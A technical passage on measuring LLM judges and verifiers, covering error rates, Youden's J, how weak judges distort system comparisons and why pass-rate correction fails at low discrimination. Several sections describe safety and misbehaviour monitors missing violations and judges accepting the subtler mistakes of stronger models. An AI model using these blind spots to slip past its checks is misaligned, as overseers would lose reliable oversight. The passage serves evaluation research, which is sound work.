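Zhou and colleagues carried out the most systematic study of why the same judge does well on some candidates and badly on others. They tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using each as both generator and verifier. The test set had 2,347 math problems, 1,196 questions of college-level knowledge, and 901 problems of reasoning in ordinary language. All had known answers, which the verifiers did not see.

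Each of the 15 models answered every problem 64 times. Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by the average share of correct answers across the models. From each set of 64 answers they took eight, four correct and four incorrect where possible, and had all the models judge them. This design let them vary difficulty, generator and verifier separately.

**Difficulty mainly affected the TPR.** In all three domains, the verifiers accepted more of the correct answers as problems got easier, while the TNR showed no consistent trend. This is probably because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a hard problem, a verifier may get the wrong answer and then reject a correct one that differs from it. To test this, Zhou and colleagues had another model read GPT-4o's explanations of its verdicts. On hard problems, that model found a mistake in GPT-4o's own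 solution in 39.1% of its false rejections. Gupta and Joshi quote the overall false rejection rate as 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

**The generator's strength mainly affected the TNR.** Gupta and Joshi's survey cites a fall in the TNR from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generator gets stronger, in a passage about how verifiers behave while a generator is being trained. As they acknowledge, the original experiment involved no training. It tested Qwen2.5-72B as a verifier on wrong mathematics answers from two different models, Llama-3.1-8B (0.68) and Qwen3-32B (0.17). Gupta and Joshi attribute their figures for false rejection on hard and easy problems to the same verifier, but those figures appear to come from the analysis of GPT-4o.

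Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, and drew one wrong answer per problem from each generator, so the fall doesn't come from strong generators failing only on harder problems. They attribute it to the kinds of mistakes the generators make. Weaker models made more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, making arithmetic mistakes or failing to give a final answer. Stronger models tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. When another model classified 98,782 wrong answers, surface errors were less common among those from more capable generators.

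Errors in the answer keys could explain part of the fall. If a key is wrong, every correct answer to that problem is marked wrong, and the problem stays in the comparison because all the generators seem to fail it. A strong generator is more likely to give the correct answer, and a verifier that accepts it will appear to have made a mistake. But this is unlikely to explain the whole trend, which appeared in all three domains and for nearly all the verifiers.

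A TNR of 0.17 is an FPR of 0.83. Even if the verifier accepted every correct answer, its J would be 0.17, and acceptance would multiply the odds that an answer was correct by only 1 ÷ 0.83, or about 1.2. With an FPR of 0.32, the multiplier could be as high as 3.1. Suppose that the weaker generator is right 30% of the time and the stronger one 70%, and that the verifier accepts 90% of the weaker generator's correct answers and all of the stronger one's:

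| Generator | Base rate | TPR | FPR | Pass rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 30% | 0.90 | 0.32 | 49% | 55% |
| Stronger | 70% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 95% | 74% |

Accepted answers from the stronger generator are still more likely to be correct, but this is almost entirely because the generator is better. Filtering raises the share of correct answers by 25 percentage points for the weaker generator and by 4 for the stronger one.

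Zhou and colleagues saw the same effect in practice. On 181 moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points behind the larger Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points. Filtering helped generators of low to middling strength the most. The strongest generators gained little, because GPT-4o missed most of their errors.

**A more capable verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty.** Across all problems, models' judging improved almost linearly with their solving ability, but Zhou and colleagues found that the relationship varied with difficulty. On medium problems, judging improved steadily with solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65 (a J of 0.3), and on hard problems in the other domains it hardly improved. On easy problems, several models could solve nearly everything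 but still differed in how well they judged, because knowing the right answer did not always help a verifier recognise a subtle error.

Some verifiers did worse than chance on hard reasoning problems, which can happen when there are few possible answers. Suppose a verifier always answers three-option questions incorrectly and accepts only candidates that match its answer. It rejects every correct candidate, so its TPR is 0. If the incorrect candidates are split evenly between the two wrong options, it accepts half of them, so its FPR is 0.5 and J is −0.5. The effect is much weaker with ten options and nearly disappears when the answer can be any number.

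The models in the main experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and current models would solve many of these problems easily, so the individual rates are out of date. Zhou and colleagues repeated parts of the study with a larger model, Qwen3-235B, and with two versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering. The TNR still fell as generators got stronger. The only difference was that the reasoning models also caught more errors on easier problems. If the TNR falls because stronger generators make subtler mistakes, a better verifier won't necessarily have a higher J, since the generators it judges are improving too.

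### Models that check their own answers

When a model checks its own work, the generator and the verifier are equally strong and have the same blind spots. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions about medical images, such as which side of the body shows an abnormality. Six small open-weight models that process images and text answered questions from five datasets. Each model then saw the image, the question and its own answer in a fresh session, and judged whether the answer was correct.

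The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers on average, and 48.5% of all their verdicts were wrong. The FPR exceeded the FNR in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, so the models failed mainly on incorrect answers, where checking matters most. Medical images seem especially difficult. For five of the models, the FPR was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on samples of medical questions than on general ones.

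A general tendency to accept answers could have produced this result, so Jin and colleagues had every model judge wrong answers from all six models, without revealing which model wrote each one. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were, they found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. If a model accepted half of the comparable errors from other models, it would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

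Two remedies did not solve the problem. One is to hide the proposed answer and have the model solve the question again. When Jin and colleagues did this for questions a model had answered wrongly, the new answer matched or was compatible with the original error in 79.0% of cases. The other is to make the model rely more on the image. When they replaced the image with a similar one, 66.4% of the false acceptances and 70.4% of the true ones persisted, so the image influenced some verdicts, but hardly more for wrong answers than for right ones.

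Jin and colleagues got better results from a narrower check, in which the model identified the smallest visible difference between its answer and an alternative, then examined the image for that difference without seeing either answer. This reversed 23.9% of the false acceptances (2,809 verdicts) and 12.1% of the true ones (1,064), which implies that the share of accepted answers that were correct rose from about 43% to about 46%. MirageCheck, a full method based on this idea, reduced the FPR by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that hid the answer, and also improved balanced accuracy. The improvement came from using a check that could contradict the answer, which a second attempt at the same question often could not do.

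### Judging research proposals

Every verifier so far had a standard to check against, even if it couldn't see that standard. A research proposal has no answer key or test to run, and experts often disagree about it. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether a proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis. They extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and removed the results. They labeled the proposals using the conference reviewers' soundness scores, excluding papers with middling scores or too much disagreement. This gave 641 sound and 458 unsound proposals.

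Ho and colleagues tried two prompts. The standard one asked for a structured assessment, while the strict one told the model to judge a proposal unsound unless it was clearly strong. The table shows five of the models and the average of all 12, with J calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Standard: TPR | Standard: FPR | Standard: J | Strict: TPR | Strict: FPR | Strict: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
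| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 98% | 0.01 | 76% | 61% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 95% | 0.04 | 25% | 13% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 74% | 0.22 | 36% | 11% | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 72% | 0.25 | 66% | 28% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 35% | 0.39 | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Average of 12 models | 92% | 74% | 0.18 | 36% | 20% | 0.16 |

On average, the strict prompt made the models far less lenient but no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. In this mix, 58% of proposals are sound, but the average model would pass 84% of all proposals under the standard prompt and 29% under the strict one. The best prompt also depends on the model. The strict prompt improved Claude Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.4, which had the highest J under the standard prompt, rejected everything under the strict one.

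The labels are imperfect because the conference reviewers had read the full papers and may have objected to problems that are not visible in the proposals. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine learning researchers label 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. Against these labels, the average FPR under the standard prompt was lower, at 64.8%. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, and the results for Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o are mainly of historical interest. The older models accepted almost everything, and the newer ones generally discriminated better.

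*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested 19 models on choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Guessing would score 50%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' label on 60% of 92 pairs. The estimated score for human researchers is 77%.

To produce the labels, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each group of three. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference agreed with those of researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Afterwards, agreement was 68% among preferences that the researcher had marked as strongly confident. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart.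 They estimated the 77% by comparing these labels with scores from researchers who were not in the same discussion.

With 92 pairs, the standard error of a score near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92), or 5.2 percentage points, so a 95% margin is about ten points either way. Fable 5's true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 50% to 70%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the same proposal can appear in up to ten pairs. Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the chance of at least one scoring 60% or more would have been roughly 40%. However, its score rose with the amount of reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and rose similarly when it scored proposals one at a time, which is some evidence that its result was not just luck.

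The human estimate has a margin of error of about nine points, so the 17-point difference between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real. But the comparison favours the researchers because, unlike the models, they discussed the proposals with a colleague before giving their final scores.

A score on pairs resembles AUROC, which is the chance that a valid candidate outscores an invalid one. If the scores of valid and invalid candidates form two bell curves of equal width, as assumed earlier, an AUROC of 0.60 corresponds to a J of at most 0.14, and one of 0.77 to a J of at most 0.40. By this rough conversion, Fable 5 is close to the average model in SoundnessBench, and the experts would be a fairly weak verifier, even on pairs selected because one proposal seemed clearly better.

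Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points, although Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders to calculate the scores. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised their scores by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs.

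Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score of any model was about 41%. With 92 pairs, guessing is a plausible explanation for a low score unless it falls below about 40%, so this result does not show that the model systematically preferred the worse proposal.

Models that judge proposals poorly can still have strong research skills in other areas. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed research problem and measured how efficiently they designed experiments and learned from the results. The best human expert on each task needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Models in that test could run experiments to find out whether their ideas worked, whereas the models in TASTE had to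 judge proposals without any results.

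## How a weak judge distorts comparisons between systems

Developers often use a judge to find out which of two systems is better. Because the same judge scores both systems, some of its error cancels out. The remaining error makes the systems look more alike than they are, and with a very weak judge the measured difference between them can almost disappear.

The formula for the pass rate explains why. Collecting the terms that contain the base rate, *b*, turns it into a straight line:

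pass rate = TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *b* = FPR + J × *b*

The line starts at the FPR and rises with slope J. For the example verifier, the pass rate is 30% if no candidates are valid and 80% if all of them are. False acceptances raise the bottom of the scale by 30 points, and weak discrimination compresses the full range of quality into 50 points of pass rate.

### Where the pass rate happens to be right

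The line crosses the true value at one point. Setting the pass rate equal to *b* gives:

crossover = FPR ÷ (1 − J) = FPR ÷ (FPR + FNR)

The example verifier wrongly accepts 30% of invalid candidates and wrongly rejects 20% of valid ones, so its pass rate is correct when 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2), or 60%, of candidates are valid. If 600 of 1,000 candidates are valid, the verifier wrongly rejects 120 of them and wrongly accepts 120 of the 400 invalid ones. It therefore passes 600, the correct number, even though 240 of its verdicts are wrong.

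The pass rate overstates quality below the crossover and understates it above, with an error proportional to the distance from the crossover. The example verifier's pass rate is 40% at a base rate of 20%, and 75% at a base rate of 90%. Lee and colleagues give a similar example of a judge with an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.1, whose crossover is at 75%.

The crossover depends heavily on leniency. In SoundnessBench, the test on research proposals, the average model had almost the same J under the standard prompt (0.18) as under the strict one (0.16), but its crossover was about 90% under the standard prompt and 24% under the strict one. If half of the proposals were sound, it would pass 83% of all proposals under the standard prompt and 28% under the strict one.

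### How many verdicts a comparison needs

Suppose 20% of system A's candidates and 40% of system B's are valid. The table shows how the example verifier and a much weaker judge would score them. The last column is the number of candidates needed from each system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

| Source of the labels | J | System A | System B | Gap | Candidates per system |
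|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 1 | 20% | 40% | 20 points | about 80 |
| TPR 0.8, FPR 0.3 | 0.5 | 40% | 50% | 10 points | about 380 |
| TPR 0.55, FPR 0.45 | 0.1 | 47% | 49% | 2 points | about 9,800 |

The gap between two systems' pass rates is J times the true gap, because subtraction cancels the offset but not the compression. The offset still distorts the ratio of the pass rates. System B produces twice as much valid work as system A, but its pass rate is 25% higher with the example verifier and 4% higher with the weaker judge.

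Ratios between systems' measured rates are more accurate when the judge makes almost no false acceptances. The judge in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) missed many responses that aligned with state positions but flagged very few others by mistake. With such a judge, each measured rate is roughly the true rate times the TPR, so a system with twice the true rate still has about twice the measured rate. When the behaviour is rare, though, even a small FPR can distort the ratio. With a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 1.5%, true rates of 2% and 4% would appear as about 2.5% and 3.4%.

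The numbers of candidates in the table come from a standard formula, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates:

candidates per system = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For the example verifier, the result is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.10², or about 380. The formula assumes the two sets of candidates are independent. Running both systems on the same problems usually reduces the number of candidates needed.

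The requirement rises so steeply because the formula squares the gap. Chen and colleagues show that, if the error rates are known, one verdict's information about the true share of valid work is J² ÷ (pass rate × (1 − pass rate)). Reducing J from 0.5 to 0.1 therefore cuts the information in each verdict by a factor of about 25. Verdicts are also noisier when the pass rate is closer to 50%, where the denominator is largest. A judge with a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0 also has a J of 0.5, but it would give the two systems pass rates of 10% and 20% and need only about 200 candidates from each.

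Values of J near 0.1 occur in practice. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict which of two chatbot responses a person would prefer, for three pairs of chatbots. The six estimates of J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, and three were 0.14. When about half of the labels and half of the verdicts are positive, a J of 0.14 means that roughly 50 verdicts carry as much information as one human label. The estimates of J are rough because each comes from fewer than 50 labelled comparisons.

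When the number of questions is fixed, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends solving the formula for the smallest difference the evaluation could detect, then using that to decide whether the evaluation is worth running. With 500 candidates per system, the smallest detectable difference in true quality is about 8 percentage points with perfect labels, 18 with the example verifier, and 89 out of a possible 100 with the weaker judge.

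A moderately good classifier weakens a comparison much less than a poor one does. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* describes planning a 2,512-patient clinical trial in which software reads the records to check whether a certain kind of conversation took place. With perfect classification, the trial could detect a difference of 5.4 percentage points. With sensitivity and specificity both at 80%, a J of 0.6, it could still detect a difference of under 10 points.

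### When the judge's error rates differ between systems

LLM verdicts are cheap, so 9,800 candidates per system may sound affordable. But the calculation assumes that the judge has the same TPR and FPR for both systems, and collecting more verdicts does nothing to make that true. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives the general relation for an old and a new version of a system:

judged gap = J × true gap + (change in TPR) × *b* + (change in FPR) × (1 − *b*)

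Here J is the judge's value for the old version and *b* is the new version's base rate. In the example, the weaker judge puts system B two points ahead of system A. If the judge's FPR were 41% for system B's candidates instead of 45%, system B's pass rate would fall by 0.04 × 0.6, or 2.4 points, and system A, the worse system, would come out ahead. A larger sample would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. With the example verifier, the FPR would have to differ by almost 17 points to reverse the ranking.

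Differences of that size exist. Li collected the code changes that 35 AI agents had submitted for 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Three LLM judges read each problem and the proposed change, without seeing the test results. Measured against the tests, their error rates for the median agent were:

| Judge | FPR | FNR | Range of FPR across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% | 7.5% to 95.0% |
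| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% | 9.5% to 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% | 2.0% to 69.0% |

The judges accepted more of the faulty changes from stronger agents. After adjusting for which problems each agent failed, Li found that the false positive rate was 21 to 26 points higher for the better half of the agents than for the other half. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that stronger generators made more convincing mistakes in mathematics and general knowledge. Some of the changes counted as faulty may be valid ones that the tests wrongly rejected, which would exaggerate the pattern, although METR's small review of failed changes found few such cases.

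An FPR that rises with ability favours the better system, which counteracts the compression and can outweigh it. Li compared 20 pairs of successive versions, chosen in advance, and found that the judges overstated the newer version's advantage by 2.8 points on average. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the test score rose by 4.0 points, too little to be statistically clear, while the judges' scores rose by 10 to 16 points. In another pair, changing the settings and surrounding software of Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the test score by only 0.4 points but raised two judges' scores by 8.0 and 9.6 points.

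The judges were still useful for a rough ranking. They ordered the 35 agents similarly to the tests, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79, and never confidently preferred a version that the tests showed to be clearly worse. Their most common mistake, made in eight of the 60 comparisons, was to declare an improvement when the tests were inconclusive. In a separate evaluation of customer service agents, however, one judge reversed a nine-point difference because it penalised a procedural habit that the official scoring ignored.

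The same problem affects comparisons between prompts. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, then used different follow-up prompts to see which led them to make unsupported claims. An automatic scorer counted the claims. On a sample of 288 responses, it scored 0.916 out of 1 on F1, a common measure of a classifier's quality. But its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% for one prompt to 33.3% for another. These rates come from small samples, and a statistical test could not rule out that the true rates were equal.

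Crayton's stronger evidence comes from 300 matched cases. In the scorer's labels, a prompt that expressed certainty produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. When two other language models labelled the same responses, the difference was 2.3 points with each, small enough to be due to chance. No human checked the labels, so the true difference is unknown, but the reported effect clearly depended on which model did the scoring.

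### Why common metrics can favour the wrong judge

Crayton's high F1 score hid the uneven errors because it pooled all the prompts. F1, accuracy and Cohen's kappa also have a more basic weakness, which is that they change with the mix of valid and invalid candidates in the labelled sample. For the example verifier, with the same TPR and FPR throughout, they would be:

| Base rate | Accuracy | F1 | Cohen's kappa | J |
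|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

F1 combines precision and TPR into one number. It equals twice the number of valid candidates accepted, divided by that same number plus the total number of errors. Correct rejections are not counted. At a base rate of 80%, a judge that accepted everything would have an F1 of 0.89, higher than the example verifier's, although its verdicts would carry no information.

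Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement between judge and labels exceeds the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement a judge would reach by accepting the same share of candidates at random. At a base rate of 1%, the example verifier agrees with the labels on 70% of candidates, but random verdicts would agree on 69%, so kappa is close to zero. *AdversaBench* (2026) traces this "high-agreement, low-kappa paradox" to work by Feinstein and Cicchetti in 1990. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports the same pattern for LLM judges that looked for violations by coding agents. Several judges agreed with human annotators on most cases but had a kappa near or below zero, largely because some kinds of violation were rare. A judge that missed every violation would also have high agreement and a kappa of zero.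 Checking how many violations a judge caught distinguishes this failure from a low kappa that is mainly due to rarity.

Raw agreement can also make a judge look better than it is when the labels are not so lopsided. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot responses, corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason for the gap, can't explain all of it, because 85% agreement with two equally common labels gives a kappa of 0.70. Their agreement figure also excludes pairs that people rated as ties, while kappa probably includes them.

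Collot and colleagues at Meta show that the choice of metric can change which judge a developer picks. They compared two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which violated a safety policy. A "positive" here is a flagged violation, though J would be the same if "positive" meant a response that wasn't flagged. The kappa values in this table are calculated from the published counts.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
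|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 63 of 83 (76%) | 47 of 83 (57%) |
| Harmless responses flagged | 133 of 917 (15%) | 69 of 917 (8%) |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Judge A catches 16 more violations than judge B but raises 64 more false alarms. Judge B has the higher accuracy because harmless responses greatly outnumber violations. Collot and colleagues conclude that judge A is the better choice, since it preserves 61% of a true difference between systems, compared with 49% for judge B.

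Judge A also flags more responses, which makes its results noisier and reduces its advantage. By the formula above, detecting a difference between violation rates of 5% and 10% would take about 2,600 responses per system with either judge. If violations were much rarer, it would take fewer with judge B than with judge A. Judge A's higher J still brings its reported gap closer to the true one.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices between judges. Each time, three judges with random error rates scored five systems whose true violation rates lay between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one that ordered the most pairs of systems correctly. The researchers then checked how often each metric, calculated on a separate labelled sample, would have selected that judge.

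| Metric | Selected the best judge | Average loss in share of pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 (average of F1 for both classes) | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

The result for balanced accuracy applies equally to J. Balanced accuracy also lost the least when violations were rare, while the loss from using accuracy more than doubled. But the simulation drew each judge's TPR and FPR at random between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than guessing. Real candidate judges are usually more alike, so the size of the advantage may be different for them. The simulation also assumed that each judge had the same error rates for all five systems, which Li's results show is often false.

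### Whether the two errors should count equally

J gives TPR and FPR equal weight, but in many uses one kind of error is much worse than the other. A strict judge with a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0 has a J of 0.5, and so does a lenient judge with a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.5. Given 1,000 candidates of which 200 are valid, the strict judge accepts 100 valid candidates and rejects everything else, including the other 100 valid ones. The lenient judge accepts all 200 valid candidates along with 400 invalid ones. A company that releases code without further review should prefer the strict judge. Mathematicians searching for a rare new proof might prefer the lenient one, since they can discard bad proofs later.

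Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, makes the objection more precise. J gives the two rates equal weight, which gives individual errors equal weight only when half of the cases are positive. If 25% of patients have a disease, choosing a test's threshold by J treats one missed patient as equal to three false alarms. If 75% have it, one false alarm counts as much as three missed patients. Smits finds it hard to imagine that an oncologist would value a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men. At a base rate of 1%, J would treat rejecting one valid candidate as equal to accepting 99 invalid ones. That weighting might suit a search for discoveries but would be reckless for unreviewed code.

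This is a good reason to consider how serious each kind of error is before using J to set an acceptance threshold, but Collot and colleagues recommend J for a different task, comparing how often systems succeed or fail. That comparison depends on how much of a true difference the judge preserves, and losing a point of TPR reduces that amount as much as adding a point of FPR does. Collot and colleagues accept that a safety team may care more about catching every violation. *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty* similarly cites Pepe's view that J is a good summary of a test when the two kinds of error are about equally serious.

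Decisions about individual candidates depend on how bad each type of error is, which the statistics can't determine. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* calls the choice of which diagnostic error matters more a clinical decision. Exact figures are often unavailable, but Smits notes that a rough idea of which error is more important to avoid is enough to set a threshold.

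## Why correcting the pass rate fails when discrimination is low

Anyone who knows a judge's error rates can convert its pass rate back into an estimate of the base rate. Since the pass rate equals FPR + J × *b*, rearranging gives:

estimated base rate = (pass rate − FPR) ÷ J

The example verifier passed 400 of 1,000 candidates, so the estimate is (0.40 − 0.30) ÷ 0.5 = 0.20, which matches the true share. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Statisticians call it the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges.

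Subtracting the FPR removes the offset from false acceptances, and dividing by J undoes the compression. But dividing by J also enlarges errors. If the measured pass rate is one point too high, the estimated base rate is two points too high when J is 0.5 and ten points when J is 0.1.

### When J is zero

When J is 0, the formula divides by zero, and no better formula exists. A judge whose TPR and FPR are both 45% passes 45% of candidates whether 1% or 99% of them are valid. Collecting a million more verdicts would make the estimate of that 45% more precise but leave the base rate just as uncertain. In the terms of the previous section, the information in each verdict is proportional to J², which is zero here.

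Adding judges helps only if they discriminate. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, three judges' verdicts can reveal the base rate without human labels if all three have a nonzero J and we know whether at least one of them is better or worse than chance. The proof uses the covariance between two judges' verdicts, which measures how much more often they agree than they would by chance. This covariance equals *b*(1 − *b*) times both judges' J values, so a judge with a J of 0 agrees with the others only by chance and doesn't help estimate the base rate.

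A deployed judge can come close to this. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that looked for faults in the conversations of agents handling transactions, and in some cases flagged almost nothing. A flag rate near zero could mean that there were few faults or that the judge missed them, and the correction formula had almost no flags to scale up. Where the judge did flag some faults, the correction suggested a true fault rate three to six times the flagged rate. That estimate is only a rough illustration, because nobody had measured the judge's false-alarm rate.

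### How the margin of error grows

In practice, researchers estimate the TPR and FPR from a labelled sample, and those estimates have errors of their own. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate:

variance = [pass rate × (1 − pass rate) ÷ *n* + (1 − *b*)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) ÷ *m*₀ + *b*² × TPR × (1 − TPR) ÷ *m*₁] ÷ J²

Here *n* is the number of unlabelled candidates with a verdict, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of labelled invalid and valid candidates. Verdicts are easy to collect, so *n* can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The other two terms shrink only with more human labels.

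Suppose there are 200 labels for each class, *n* is very large and half of all candidates are valid. For a judge that is right 80% of the time on each class, each of the last two terms is 0.25 × 0.16 ÷ 200 = 0.0002. Their sum is 0.0004, and dividing it by J² = 0.36 gives a variance of 0.0011. The standard error is the square root of this, 3.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of ±6.5 points. For a judge that is right 55% of the time on each class, the terms are only about 50% larger, but J² is 0.01, so the margin is ±49 points.

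| Judge right on each class | J | Margin with 200 labels per class | Total labels for a margin of ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9 | ±2.4 points | about 90 |
| 90% | 0.8 | ±3.7 points | about 220 |
| 80% | 0.6 | ±6.5 points | about 680 |
| 70% | 0.4 | ±11 points | about 2,000 |
| 60% | 0.2 | ±24 points | about 9,200 |
| 55% | 0.1 | ±49 points | about 38,000 |
| No judge, human labels only | | ±4.9 points | about 380 |

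The last row gives the most important comparison. If the 400 labelled candidates are a random sample, researchers can report the share that the human raters found valid. That share is a more precise estimate than the corrected one from a judge that is right 80% of the time, even with unlimited verdicts.

Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. If half of the candidates are valid and the judge is equally accurate on valid and invalid ones, it must be right more than about 85% of the time, a J of 0.71. If 20% are valid, it must be right about 89% of the time. The LLM verifier on MATH-500 had a J of only 0.50, and the best model on the research proposals in SoundnessBench had a J of 0.39.

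*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 result by Greiner that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. For example, if the true base rate is 20%, the judge that is right 55% of the time gives a raw pass rate of 47%, which is 27 points too high. With 200 labels per class, the corrected estimate is centred near the truth but has a standard error of 29 points. The variance formula is also unreliable for such a judge, because J is only 0.1 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.05. An unlucky sample could put the estimate of J near zero, which would make the corrected estimate almost arbitrary.

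### Intervals and the choice of labels

A corrected estimate therefore needs a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues calculate one from the variance formula, adding a few imaginary successes and failures to each count to adjust for small samples. In simulations with a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.3, 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels, their interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time at every base rate. An interval calculated from the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except near the crossover point.

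The method was also tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot responses. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human labels for 10% of the comparisons, the correction reduced the average error in the estimated win rates of all six chatbots. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but at 18 to 27 points, they were too wide to separate chatbots of similar quality.

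Researchers who can choose how many valid and invalid candidates to label can narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a pilot sample of about ten of each and then aiming for this ratio:

invalid labels ÷ valid labels = (1 ÷ pass rate − 1) × √(FPR ÷ FNR)

For the example verifier, the rule gives a ratio of 1.5 × √1.5, or about 1.8 labeled invalid candidates for each valid one. With 200 labels in total, this ratio reduces the margin of error from ±14.7 points for an equal split to ±13.2. But the rule assumes a judge that is nearly always right. For this weaker verifier, the variance formula gives a best ratio of about 4.6 to 1 and a margin of ±12.4 points. A random sample, with four invalid candidates for each valid one, does practically as well. The human labels in that random sample would give a margin of ±5.5 points without the verifier.

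### Estimates below zero

Dividing by a small J can also produce impossible base rates. The expected pass rate always lies between the FPR and the TPR, as *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) points out for medical tests, but sampling errors can put the measured rate outside that range. The formula gives a negative base rate if the measured rate is below the estimated FPR, and a base rate above 100% if it is above the estimated TPR.

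The estimated base rate can easily be negative when valid candidates are rare. At a true base rate of 1%, the example verifier passes 30.5% of candidates. If researchers estimate its FPR from 100 labelled invalid candidates, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points. The estimated FPR then has roughly a 45% chance of exceeding the pass rate, which makes the estimated base rate negative.

In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) had four language models recommend films, toys and local businesses, and used an LLM judge to check whether each recommended title was in the relevant catalogue. In the film catalogue, MovieLens, the judge flagged 0.6% to 2.7% of the titles as missing. Ravikumar corrected these rates using a sample of titles he had labelled by hand, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

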